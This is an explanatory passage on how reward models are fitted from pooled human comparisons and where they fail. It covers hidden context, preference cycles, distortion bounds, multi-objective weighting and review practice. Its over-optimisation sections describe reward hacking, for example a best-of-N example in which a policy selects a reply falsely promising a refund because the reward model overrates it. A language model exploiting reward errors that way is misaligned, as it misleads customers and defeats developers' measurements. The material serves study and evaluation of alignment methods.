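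*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training teaches the chatbot not to mention the grants. The paper calls the missing fact (a user's income, or whether the parcel broke) hidden context. If the firm gave the reward model data on whether each parcel broke, the model could score Y higher for customers with broken parcels.

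The firm would learn more from customers who made more mistakes. People make more mistakes when little is at stake, so how often they choose each option carries some information about how much they care. If each customer chose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the utilities above, those with intact parcels would pick X only 73% of the time, while those with broken ones would almost always pick Y. X would then win just 44% of comparisons, and the fitted scores would favour Y. If everyone chose more consistently, as though each difference in utility were twice as large, X would win 53% of comparisons and the scores would favour X again.

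Pooled preferences can also form a cycle even when every customer has a consistent ranking. Suppose three equal groups rank replies A, B and C, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of customers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Since each reply beats one rival two-thirds of the time and loses to the other just as often, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. The firm might mistake the tie for indifference, although every customer has a favourite. If the first group cared ten times as much as the others, A could be by far the best reply on average, but the data would be the same if customers always chose the reply they preferred in each pair.

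### What the fitted scores recover

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each reply wins. The proof assumes that the data cover every pair equally often and that the reward model can give any reply any score.

A reply's Borda count depends on which other replies it is compared with. Suppose the firm adds Z, a badly written version of Y. The 60% with intact parcels rank the replies X, Y, Z, and the 40% with broken ones rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 70%, so Y now scores higher than X although nobody's preference between the two has changed. The majority could reverse this by pretending to prefer Z to Y, which would cut Y's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences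 in this way.

The scores do rank replies by average utility if people's departures from the average behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every reply. Broken parcels violate this condition because they affect the value of one reply far more than the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings would make this possible, because fitting them by least squares recovers the average, but one customer's 7 would still have to mean the same as another's.

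#### When everyone agrees and the scores do not

A real reward model can't score each reply independently, because it calculates every score from features of the reply. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting, like a wide class of similar methods, can violate two basic requirements. One is Pareto optimality, which here means that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply must score higher. The other is that if the majority's choices form a ranking that some weighted sum could reproduce, the fitted scores must give the same ranking.

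Their construction is easy to follow with two features, formality and detail. Most customers value both equally, while a minority wants as little formality as possible and doesn't care about detail. The firm compares three replies:

| Reply | Formality | Detail | Majority's value (sum of both) | Minority's value (minus formality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
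| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups rank the replies in opposite orders, so customers split in the same proportion on every pair, and the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. Going from the third reply to the second adds a point of each feature, but going from the second to the first adds only a point of formality. These two steps can raise the score equally only if detail has a weight of zero. Suppose someone edits the third reply so that it loses a little formality and gains a larger amount of detail. Both groups prefer the new version, but the fitted function gives it a lower score. Ge and colleagues complete the proof by adding copies of all three replies, altered so slightly that the weights hardly change.

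Thousands of raters are rarely unanimous, so this result has limited importance for ordinary RLHF. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) apply it to systems that developers train on a few written principles, with each principle acting as a voter. The reward model could then score one reply above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy also find failures with more flexible reward functions, both polynomials of any fixed degree and networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more.

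Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which meets both requirements but replaces the usual fitting procedure. Hollender and Kraiczy keep that procedure and restore Pareto optimality for weighted sums by assuming that the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly, with differences of equal size. Such a dataset is idealised, and the majority requirement can still fail with it. Their result suggests that the firm should look for features, such as detail, that rarely vary on their own in its comparisons.

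### How much average utility the procedure can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by dividing the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that a method produces. The distortion of the method is the worst value this ratio can take over all populations. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by β. A high β means consistent choices. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

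(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β)),

which is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 5.0 when β is 10.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose β is 10 and there are many possible replies. 32% of customers value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0. The remaining 68% value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. The special reply then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other reply, so we can't tell from the data which one is special. Yet the special reply has an average utility of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for each of the others.

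RLHF can do worse than this lower limit. With no penalty or limit on distance from the starting policy, its distortion is at least about β for large β and at most a multiple of β². With a limit on that distance, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most of the comparisons involve a popular reply that the starting policy hardly ever produces. The fitted scores mainly reflect how the other replies fare against that one, and they misrank the replies that the system can choose between. It is still unknown whether a loss this large can occur when the compared replies come from the starting policy, so a developer has good reason to collect comparisons that way.

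Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not use scores. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons on average. For the cycle of A, B and C, with no limit on distance from the starting policy, it would give each reply a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the lower limit that applies to all methods, whatever the starting policy and whichever pairs are compared.

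That guarantee covers the average over the whole population, so a minority could still fare badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the system answer different groups differently. With enough comparisons, their method, GLHF, achieves the same bound for every group on a list specified in advance, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons for training and held-out ratings to measure utility. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 under NLHF. The method works best when members of a group share a favourite, as customers with broken parcels do, but it can't help if the firm doesn't know whose parcel broke. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among all the responses a language model could write.

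### Why a small average error can mislead

Suppose all customers agree, so pooling loses nothing, and the reward model is almost perfect. The language model can write 1,000 replies to a message, all equally likely. Of these, 990 are worth 5, nine are worth 8, and one is worth 0 because it promises a refund that the firm doesn't give. The reward model scores 999 replies correctly and gives the false promise a 10. Its average error is 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01.

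One way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N: sample N replies and send the one with the highest score.

| Replies sampled (N) | Average score of the reply sent | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| 10 | 5.31 | 5.21 |
| 100 | 7.09 | 6.14 |
| 1,000 | 9.26 | 2.94 |

At first, sampling more replies mostly finds good ones. But the false promise is chosen whenever it is in the sample, which happens 63% of the time with 1,000 draws. The score keeps rising, while customers get worse replies than they would with no optimisation.

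The KL penalty delays this but doesn't prevent it. Under the formula for the best policy, the false promise makes up 1.2% of replies when λ is 2, 11% when λ is 1 and 83% when λ is 0.5.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a reward model can have a small average error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning one that falls far short of the best policy. A low enough error does guarantee low regret, as long as the data cover every possibility. But for any fixed level of error, however small, some data distributions still allow high regret. They found similar failures when training includes a penalty for leaving the starting policy.

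The example shows why both parts of the result are true. To rank the false promise above the good replies, a reward model must overrate it by 8 points, which adds 0.008 to the average error. A reward model with an average error below 0.008 therefore can't rank it first. If the false promise were one reply in a billion, the average error would have to be below 0.000000008 to rule this out, and no developer could check that from a sample of comparisons.

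#### Measurements of over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports their finding that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the gold score, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N sampling. They also found that the gap between the imperfect model's score and the gold score grows predictably.

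Later work finds the same pattern with newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trains reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a gold model with 70 billion. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the amount of comparison data fits the results well. Over the 500-fold range of data tested, that square root grows by only about 40%, so extra comparisons bring slow improvement.

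Updating the reward model during training lets raters correct whatever the system has learned to exploit, but the system may then over-optimise the updated model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests such updates with a stronger model as the expert judge. When the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the system over-optimised it within 200 training steps after every update. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments resisted over-optimisation better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before. Experiments with a model as judge can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the reward model, so they may understate over-optimisation.

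### Weighting several reward models

Developers usually want several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If they merge the comparisons for both and fit one reward model, the data determine the trade-off and nobody chooses it. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content.

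| Reward model | Scored the harmful reply higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard fit | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional fit, cautious ranking | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each reply. The cautious version ranks replies by a score near the bottom of the range. A reply that is helpful but harmful has a wide range and so ranks low. The cautious ranking produced the improvement, since the same model had an error rate of 32.1% without it. These tests cover only the reward models, and training a language model against them might expose other weaknesses.

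A developer who fits a separate reward model for each quality can choose the weights openly, but equal weights may not mean equal importance. The unit of a Bradley–Terry score depends on how consistently people choose. If 95% of raters agree on which of two replies is less harmful, the harmlessness scores differ by 2.94, and if 70% agree on which is more helpful, the helpfulness scores differ by 0.85. An equally weighted sum then counts the harmlessness difference about three and a half times as much, perhaps only because harm is easier to recognise.

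Some methods avoid weighted sums because fixed weights can miss good trade-offs. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, use the Chebyshev rule to decide how much each training example counts when training reward models, and vary the weights to explore the available trade-offs.

Whichever rule the developer uses, the people who later use the system may want different weights. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that training on one fixed weighting causes a loss that these users can't fully undo. Suppose half of a model's replies to risky questions are helpful but careless, scoring 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and half are refusals, scoring 0 and 10. The developer trains the model with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and with λ = 1. The combined scores are 8 and 2, so training makes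 careless replies exp(6), or about 403, times as common as refusals. A hospital with the opposite weights could sample several replies and keep the one it prefers, but to get a refusal it would need about 404 samples on average from the trained model, compared with two from the starting model.

Gans therefore recommends applying preferences as late as possible when objectives may change. Training on a fixed weighting still makes sense if the objective is stable and the reward measures it well, or if users would struggle to apply their own preferences. The hospital might also prefer a network that takes the weights as input, if training covered weights like the hospital's.

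### What a reviewer should ask for

Most of these problems don't show up in a single accuracy figure. In the parcel example, a reward model that scores X higher matches the choices of 60% of customers, which includes everyone whose parcel arrived intact and no one whose parcel broke. The reviewer should ask for agreement rates by subgroup, and for people's ratings of how much each reply matters to them in addition to their choices. This still won't reveal groups that the developer didn't think to record, although a wide range of scores under a distributional fit can suggest where to look for them.

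The reviewer should also ask how accurate the reward model is on replies the system produces after optimisation. In the example with the false promise, the average error is 0.01 on the starting model's replies and 6.3 on the replies that score highest out of 1,000. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* reports that better reward models generally agree more closely and more robustly with the expert. Measuring agreement before training can therefore tell a developer something about the reward model, but it can't replace a test on the replies produced after optimisation.

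Finally, people whose comparisons did not train the reward model should rate the system's replies at several levels of optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise advises testing the final system on held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts. The levels need to extend past the one the developer plans to use. Someone who rated the firm's replies only at 1, 10 and 100 samples would see steady improvement and might reasonably decide to try 1,000.
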